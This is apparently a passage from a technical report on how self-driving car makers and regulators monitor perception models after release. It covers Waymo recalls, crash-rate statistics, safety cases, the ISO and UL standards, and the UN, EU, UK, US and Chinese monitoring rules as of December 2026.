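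### Waymo's recalls of driverless cars

Waymo owns every robotaxi it recalls, so it can inspect any car's recordings and restrict the whole fleet within a day. As a result, its recall filings are unusually informative. They describe a mixture of causes.

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, the software sometimes classified a car as blocking the school bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

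The cars detected the school buses, but a software update had introduced a planning error. An image comparison would have shown more school buses in September than in July because the holidays had ended, and engineers would rightly have dismissed the change as seasonal. Waymo's field monitoring counted what the cars did, so it found the first known event, on 22 September, without relying on a complaint. Its engineers traced the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events.

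Waymo said the corrected software, which all the cars had by 17 November, performed better than human drivers around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, counts 19 incidents the district had documented, already more than the 12 citations in the company's filing.

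On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most incidents could come after the fix even if it had greatly reduced their rate, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came nearly a year later. For example, if there were ten incidents in those nine weeks and eleven in the following fifty, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 80%. The proper measure is the number of incidents per stopped school bus that the cars met in each period, which would also account for holidays and a growing fleet.

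The flood recall of May 2026 also began with a correct detection. An unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The condition was rare, but the failure was the decision to drive on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding.

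The freeway recall is the most plausible case of a perception gap. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording leaves open how much of the problem was perception, and whether such closures were missing from the development data, had become more common, or were present but badly learned. The thirteen events fell on three days, so they probably represent far fewer than thirteen independent situations.

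Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars entered closed lanes in eleven more incidents, without collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. Days after the ban, it filed two recalls, one for entering closed lanes and one for failing to obey manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The closed-lane recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo maintains that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which could be true overall even if they still enter closed lanes.

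| Case | Cause given in the public record | Evidence that inputs had changed |
|---|---|---|
| FSD in reduced visibility | Warning software missed glare and obscurants, or alerted too late | None; the conditions are common |
| Autopilot | Controls did not keep drivers attentive | None |
| Waymo and school buses | A software release altered the prediction of other road users | None needed to explain the failure |
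| Waymo and the flooded road | The car detected the water but did not stop | A rare condition, correctly detected |
| Waymo and closed freeway lanes | Wrong priorities, unrecognised construction zones, or both | Possible, but not documented |

None of these files compares field data with development data, so we cannot tell from them how much earlier, if at all, such a comparison would have raised an alarm. It probably would not have raised one for the school buses or the flooded road. It might have for glare and closed lanes, if engineers had already thought to count those conditions.

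### Crashes without a denominator

Investigations start from harm or from a visible violation, so they collect the worst outcomes. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 reported crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026 alone, four of them fatal. The visibility file holds nine crashes from a much longer period, which NHTSA selected because visibility was poor. They are useful for studying how the warning fails, but they can't be used to estimate how much poor visibility raises the risk.

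Comparing the crash rates in reduced and clear visibility requires crash counts and mileage for both. If 9% of FSD crashes and 9% of FSD miles occur in reduced visibility, the crash rate is the same as in clear conditions. If 9% of crashes but only 1% of miles occur in reduced visibility, the rate there is about ten times as high. Crash counts alone would not show the difference. Dividing the nine crashes by the 9 billion supervised miles that Abbaspour and colleagues report for Tesla would give a tiny rate, but the crash count is probably incomplete, and most of those miles were presumably driven in good visibility.

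The definition of a crash "with FSD" also varies. According to the senators, Tesla's safety statistics include a crash only if the system was active within five seconds of it. NHTSA uses 30 seconds in its general reporting order and 15 in its July letter. If the system steers into danger and the driver takes control ten seconds before impact, the crash would be missing from Tesla's statistics but meet both of NHTSA's definitions.

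Data on how much a feature is used can settle an investigation. NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked car by phone, after comparing the number of crashes with millions of sessions. Crashes occurred in a fraction of 1% of sessions, and almost all caused only minor property damage. The argument had to include severity, since even 0.1% of two million sessions would be 2,000 crashes. For Waymo, NHTSA recorded about two million miles of driving a week in autumn 2025, which is enough to calculate a rate per mile but not per school bus encountered.

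Outside researchers can rarely repeat such calculations. The senators complain that Tesla regularly redacts the details of its crash reports as confidential business information, and the July letter allows the company to request the same treatment for its answers. Tesla could therefore give NHTSA the number of glare examples in its training set while the public version of the reply omits it.

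## The safety argument for monitoring, in standards and regulation

A manufacturer needs grounds for believing that its cars are safe long before an incident on the road leads to an investigation, and it usually sets them out in a safety case. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence together with a structured chain of arguments. It must be approved before the system goes into use, and the manufacturer must keep it valid for as long as the system operates.

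For a perception model, the part of the argument that concerns drift has five premises:

1. The model met its targets on the test data.
2. The test data represents the ODD.
3. The field data stays like the test data.
4. If the field data departs from the test data, the manufacturer finds out in time.
5. Once the manufacturer knows, it takes action that works.

If all five hold, the model continues to meet its targets on real roads. But field data eventually diverges from the test data, and the conclusion then depends on detecting the change and acting on it.

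The offline comparison directly tests whether field data still resembles test data, so it is one way to detect a departure. In the first weeks after release, when the world has had little time to change, it also provides evidence on whether the test data represented the ODD. It does not support the test result itself or ensure that anyone acts on a detected departure.

### Objections to the premises

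A model can meet its target on the test data and still miss the pedestrians who matter most for safety, because test scores usually average over all objects. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nearby objects are usually more relevant to safety than distant ones. Suppose the test data contains 10,000 pedestrians, 500 of them within 20 metres, and two models each miss 100. If the first model misses only distant pedestrians and half of the second model's misses are within 20 metres, both have a miss rate of 1%, but the second misses 10% of the nearby pedestrians. Developers can address this by setting separate targets for the distances and conditions that matter, and the same categories can serve as bins for the drift comparison.

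This remedy is harder to apply to end-to-end systems, in which one model turns sensor data directly into driving decisions and does not have to output pedestrian detections. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents on vehicle rules, Japan raised the black-box nature of these systems at a UN working group in October 2026 and proposed discussing whether they need separate requirements.

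It is difficult to show that the test data represents the ODD because nobody can list everything relevant in an ODD. Abrecht and colleagues consider a complete list practically impossible. They propose collecting data under varied real conditions, so that unspecified details are included by chance, and using monitoring to find what the specification left out. The manufacturer then corrects its claim of representativeness after release, which is uncomfortable because the first customers drive before the correction. This approach also needs a random sample of field data as well as triggered uploads.

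Field data will not resemble test data for ever, and a comparison that finds no difference does not prove that there is none. A manufacturer can defend a narrower claim, for example that last quarter's field data differed from the reference set by less than a stated tolerance on stated features. The manufacturer has to renew such a claim regularly. The claim also doesn't cover concept shift, for which the manufacturer has to follow changes in the law. In comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, accepted that a manufacturer's safety management system should support collecting and integrating updated traffic rules, but objected to making compliance with those rules a fixed federal design requirement.

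Monitoring may detect a shift too late. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, or three million miles in total, and a shift raises the rate of serious events from 1.0 to 1.5 per million miles. If the change is sudden and the manufacturer finds it after 37 days (a month of data and a week of analysis), about 55 additional events will have happened. If the same change builds up evenly over a year and the manufacturer finds it after 100 days, about 20 will have happened. A monthly comparison therefore suits gradual changes. Sudden changes call for on-board monitors and, when the manufacturer's own updates cause them, for releasing each update to a small part of the fleet first.

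Statistics help engineers least with the last premise. A team may raise an alarm that nobody has the authority to act on, as in the companies where Gopinath and colleagues found that nobody owned the chain from data to model. It may also retrain a model when the fault is a camera setting. Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy, in place at deployment, that specifies immediate actions, an assessment of the alert's impact and the steps to fix the problem. A team can audit and rehearse such a plan before release, so it need not wait for a real emergency to gather evidence for the premise.

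### The rule of three

Drift would matter less if manufacturers could simply count serious crashes. The difficulty is that safe driving provides evidence very slowly.

If a car has a constant rate of r serious events per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives

rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

After n miles without an event, one can say with 95% confidence that the event rate is below 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show at this confidence level that serious events occur less than once per million miles, a manufacturer needs three million event-free miles. If one event occurs along the way, the requirement rises to 4.7 million miles, and with two events to 6.3 million.

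Even a car whose true event rate is half the limit will probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving three million miles without an event. Showing a death rate below one per 100 million miles, close to the American average for all traffic, takes 300 million miles without a death. Waymo drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025 and would need almost three years at that pace.

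The calculation assumes that the same system drives all the miles. A retrained perception model can fail where the old one succeeded, so miles driven with the old version count only partly towards the new one. How much they count is a matter of engineering judgement. A change to the passenger display should not affect the count, but a new perception network resets most of it. Changes outside perception may do the same, since Waymo's school-bus failures followed a release that altered the prediction of other road users. If a company drives two million miles a week and releases a major update every six weeks, it collects 12 million miles per version. If no events occur in those miles, they show a rate below one per four million miles, but the count starts again with the next major update.

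In supervised systems, drivers correct many errors before they become crashes. Event-free miles therefore reflect how the driver and the system perform together, and provide little evidence of how often the perception model fails.

Drift can show up much sooner than a change in the crash rate. Detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 serious events per million miles takes about 165 million miles, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Detecting that the share of pedestrians who appear at night has risen from 20% to 40% takes only a few dozen independent drives, though that shift may be harmless.

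The rule of three also limits what a manufacturer can claim about conditions that its development data lacks. If 100,000 independent, randomly chosen drives contain no example of some condition, the true share of drives with that condition is probably below 3 in 100,000. A fleet that makes 200,000 drives a day could still encounter it on about six drives a day.

*Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) also treats the hours of driving needed to demonstrate safety as infeasible. It proposes testing selected scenarios instead, many of them in simulation. A car that passes would enter monitored deployment, in which the applicant must upload detailed driving data. This field data makes up for what the tests before approval could not establish.

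### What the standards require

ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Conforming to a standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for instance when a working camera faces low sun and the model misses the car ahead. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults. ISO 21448 describes four steps by which harm arises, and Abrecht and colleagues illustrate them with a new kind of road sign that requires drivers to stop. The sign is the triggering condition. It exposes a functional insufficiency, the model's inability to recognise such signs. This inability comes from the lack of similar signs in the training data, which Abrecht and colleagues call a safety concern. The wrong label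 is an output insufficiency, and the car's failure to stop is the hazardous behaviour. If the model mistakes the new sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still behaves correctly.

Data drift does not always put people at risk. It changes how often triggering conditions occur, but three other things must also go wrong before anyone is in danger.

According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 of ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires field monitoring during operation to check whether the estimate of that risk was correct and to identify new risks as the surroundings change. This is the closest the standard comes to requiring manufacturers to look for drift. The clause does not require them to compare datasets, so a manufacturer could base its monitoring on incident reports and customer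 complaints.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO already lists it as due for revision. Clause 11 describes a dataset life cycle of safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Safety analysis fills about six pages and maintenance less than one, although a reference set would need updating during maintenance.

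Clause 14 covers measures during operation. Its headings include "Continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument", field data collection, the evaluation of field risk and countermeasures against it. The last listed step is to retrain, revalidate, reapprove and redeploy the model. The sequence closely matches the premises about detection and action, but the material on field data collection covers only about a page, and no heading in the document names a drift measure.

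The specification also treats field monitoring outside the vehicle as a possible indirect influence on safety. It does not cover developing AI elements outside the vehicle, though developers may use it as a reference where nothing more specific exists. An embedding network that runs on a manufacturer's server to compare datasets is such an element. A safety case that relies on the network's output should therefore include evidence that the network works, and the manufacturer has to decide for itself what evidence is enough.

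Abbaspour and colleagues describe existing standards as high-level guidance and try to turn the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800 into measurable requirements. Each requirement has a performance indicator, and a chain of records links it to a safety requirement for the model. Engineers who find a shift in the share of night images could then look up which safety requirement depends on it.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, goes furthest in linking measurements to the safety argument. It requires a safety case and safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a metric and a threshold and is attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric's value goes beyond the threshold, the claim no longer holds as written. The developer chooses both the metric and the threshold.

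A drift measure can serve as an indicator of this kind. With the miss rates used earlier, 5% by day and 15% at night, each increase of ten percentage points in the share of pedestrians encountered at night raises the overall miss rate by one point. If the safety case starts from a night share of 20% and allows the overall miss rate to rise by one point, the threshold for the night share is 30%, provided that the miss rates by day and at night stay the same. Checking that assumption requires a separate indicator based on labelled field data.

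SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Continuous Monitoring and Improvement after Deployment* (2023) is voluntary guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. It recommends using data from deployed fleets to confirm initial assumptions about risk, and outlines ways to analyse known and unknown variations in the operating environment. This comes close to describing a drift comparison.

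| Document | What it demands after release | Drift measure or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Requires a field monitoring process | Sets none |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Covers field data collection, risk evaluation and repeated review of the assurance argument | None among its headings |
| UL 4600 | Requires safety performance indicators tied to claims | Leaves both to the developer |
| AVSC practice of 2023 | Recommends continuous monitoring and improvement | Outlines approaches to analysis |

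An auditor can use these documents to check that a monitoring process exists, but not to decide whether a PSI of 0.2 on image brightness is acceptable. A universal threshold would make little sense, because the same distance between datasets can degrade one model's performance but not another's.

### Monitoring law in December 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. These systems perform the whole driving task within their ODD, so the texts do not cover a system like Tesla's FSD (Supervised). One text is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals under a 1958 agreement.

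Neither the UN regulation nor the global technical regulation binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. The rules are therefore due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The global technical regulation takes effect only through national law. Each country is expected to start a process for incorporating all or part of it, and a country that cannot do so has to tell the forum why (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

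Both texts put less emphasis on tests before approval and more on evidence gathered afterwards. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to monitor and report performance continuously after deployment, and that auditors will check their safety management systems.

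A manufacturer has to report certain occurrences soon after they happen and send other information periodically. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which supported adoption, found the thresholds in the draft too vague. One depended on whether somebody received "medical attention", which by its reading could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Another depended on whether the car needed towing, which an automated car may need after a minor knock to a sensor disables it. SAE International noted the opposite problem in April, that the text requires no report if a car in trouble stops in an unsafe place, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises its submission.

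Cars will also need a recorder for safety-relevant data. A May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), set the interval for images at seven seconds before to seven seconds after the recorded moment. These clips can help reconstruct an accident, but a collection of them would overrepresent safety-relevant events even more than data from ordinary upload triggers does. CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data retention would needlessly raise storage costs. Suppliers may well want to delete ordinary driving data first, although a drift comparison depends on it.

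Work on the monitoring rules has continued since June. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed occurrence classes with measurable criteria and an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. In November the forum received a guidance document that also covers monitoring after deployment. The working group will discuss the subject at its meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.

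In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last amended in March 2026, already governs fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on fixed routes between hubs, or in automated parking. The regulation distinguishes in-service monitoring, meaning data that the manufacturer collects itself or gets from other sources, from in-service reporting, meaning data that it submits to the authorities that approve vehicle types. Both are meant to provide evidence of safety performance in the field.

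Two definitions in this regulation are relevant to drift. Operational safety includes hazards from missed detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight, so the law covers perception gaps even when all the hardware works. Unreasonable risk means a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. If a fleet drives more at night, human drivers would also have more crashes on the same trips, so the manufacturer has to adjust the human benchmark to the new mix of driving conditions before it can tell whether the risk has become unreasonable.

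The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly excludes vehicles that come under type approval, but it obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account in future vehicle rules. Those requirements include data governance, record-keeping and accuracy. The obligation does not cover the Act's article on monitoring after sale, which is in a different chapter. UN regulations enter EU law more directly, since the type-approval system incorporates them either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025).

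Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system of authorisation, operator licensing and in-use regulation. The detailed duties depend on secondary legislation that the government still has to write (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*). These duties might resemble those in *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a proposal by the British transport research organisation TRL. The manufacturer would immediately report any event showing that the safety case was no longer valid, and would send other monitoring data periodically so that the regulator could follow trends.

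Under TRL's rule, if a safety case claims that field data stays within a tolerance of the reference set, crossing that tolerance invalidates the claim and calls for an immediate report, even if no car has driven any worse. A manufacturer could avoid such reports by setting a loose tolerance or by not making the claim. A better claim would be that the manufacturer will investigate any departure from the tolerance within a set number of days, because then only a missed deadline would invalidate it.

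In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires a safety case. The main duty is NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which covers automated driving and driver-assistance systems. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to collect these reports for three more years, with lighter requirements and a sharper focus on safety-critical information. The reports provide crash counts, but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates or any data on ordinary driving. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, data monitoring and continuous safety monitoring. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, so final guidance is still some time away.

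China helped lead the drafting of the global regulation and is preparing a mandatory standard on the same basis. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says the standard will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not need one within their ODD. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), published the same day, 26 June, reported that drafting was complete and the standard had entered the approval process. A separate mandatory standard on data recorders for automated driving, GB 44497-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

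| Jurisdiction | Position in December 2026 | What the manufacturer keeps or reports |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted automatically in January 2027 unless enough countries object | Occurrence reports, periodic reports, on-board recordings |
| European Union | In force for fully automated vehicles in three uses | In-use data on safety performance, to the approval authorities |
| United Kingdom | Act passed, detailed rules to come | Not yet fixed |
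| United States | Crash-reporting order, with renewal requested | Crashes that meet the order's criteria |
| China | Mandatory standard in preparation, recorder standard in force | On-board recordings of automated driving |

None of these rules sets a drift measure or an alarm threshold. A manufacturer could comply with all of them without comparing field data with development data, but any claim of continued performance in its safety case would then be hard to defend.

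In-service monitoring is less developed in practice than the legal texts suggest. CERTAIN, a research project funded by the European Commission, is designing a system for in-service monitoring and reporting. In *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 7 April 2026), the project describes in-use safety assessment as "conceptual, not yet operational". Periodic technical inspections, which check brakes and lights at a garage, were not designed to assess perception models. CERTAIN has gathered requirements from manufacturers and approval authorities, but its report on governance was still in preparation.

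### From a drift alarm to a response

Most drift alarms will be false or will flag harmless shifts, because harmful shifts are rare. Suppose a harmful shift is present in 20 of 1,000 weeks, and a weekly test raises an alarm in 80% of those weeks and 5% of the others. The test would raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Withdrawing a function at each alarm would therefore inconvenience customers without protecting them about three times out of four.

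If the manufacturer instead responds by labelling a sample of field data, and this second test has the same error rates as the first, about 13 correct alarms and two or three false ones remain, so 84% are correct. But the two tests together miss seven of the 20 harmful weeks, and labelling takes time. The misses and the delay are tolerable for a slow shift, which the next weekly test may catch, but much less so for a sudden one.

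The level of alarm has to depend on the hazard as well as the size of the drift. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity. Drift in the share of rural roads may only need to be noted, while even a small increase in lost cargo on motorways deserves immediate attention.

| What the data shows | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A feature has passed its tolerance, and errors there would rarely injure anyone | Label a sample in the next regular round | Data team |
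| A feature linked to a severe hazard has passed its tolerance | Label a sample at once and pause related updates | Safety engineer |
| Cars are meeting a dangerous condition that the development data lacks | Restrict the function first, then collect and label data | Senior safety manager |
| Labelled data shows errors above the target for a severe hazard | Restrict the function, inform the authority and repair the model | Senior safety manager, with the authority |

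In the third case, the manufacturer should not wait for labels, because it has no evidence that the model can handle the condition. In the other cases, some evidence from before release is still valid.

Indicators of how the cars behave can help to choose the level. At the UN working group in October, the European Commission presented a test of two such indicators, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to a collision at current speeds. The test used recordings of human driving in the United States, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Each indicator's score is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen moment of normal driving, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance indicator scored 0.883 and the time indicator 0.832. Near-misses come later than a shift in the images but earlier than injuries, and they show whether the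 car coped. If drift in fog images coincides with shorter distances in fog, a manufacturer has good reason to restrict the function before the labels arrive.

Restricting a function also has drawbacks. When it switches off in fog, a person has to drive in the same fog and may drive worse than the system would have. A robotaxi passenger may lose the trip and take an ordinary car instead. The relevant comparison is between the system's risk after the shift and the risk of whatever replaces it. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk supports the same comparison.

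Companies differ in their power to restrict a driving function. A robotaxi company can change its fleet's ODD within hours, as Waymo did after one of its cars drove into floodwater. To restrict a function, a carmaker has to send an update to vehicles that its customers own and may have bought for that function. Its supplier may be the only company able to identify the conditions the model cannot handle. Britain has suggested to the UN working group that authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the car, and listed withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties.

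Authorities can intervene as well. In the procedure of de Gelder and Op den Camp, an independent assessor advises and the authority decides. If a car fails only its low-light tests, for example, the authority could approve it for use between sunrise and sunset. It could also impose this kind of condition after approval, in response to a drift alarm. Britain's Act allows the government to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. European approval authorities can demand corrective measures or withdraw an approval. NHTSA does not issue approvals, so it relies on recalls. US states can also impose limits. According to Sinkewicz, California banned Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways in autumn 2026.

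Slow approval of a repaired model lengthens the period in which cars drive with a known weakness or without the function. The Netherlands proposed in October that authorities should audit how a manufacturer manages AI, including its data, model changes and operational monitoring, so that model updates would not need fresh approval. Faster updates would shorten the response to drift, but they would also restart the count of event-free miles more often, so the safety case would depend more on monitoring.
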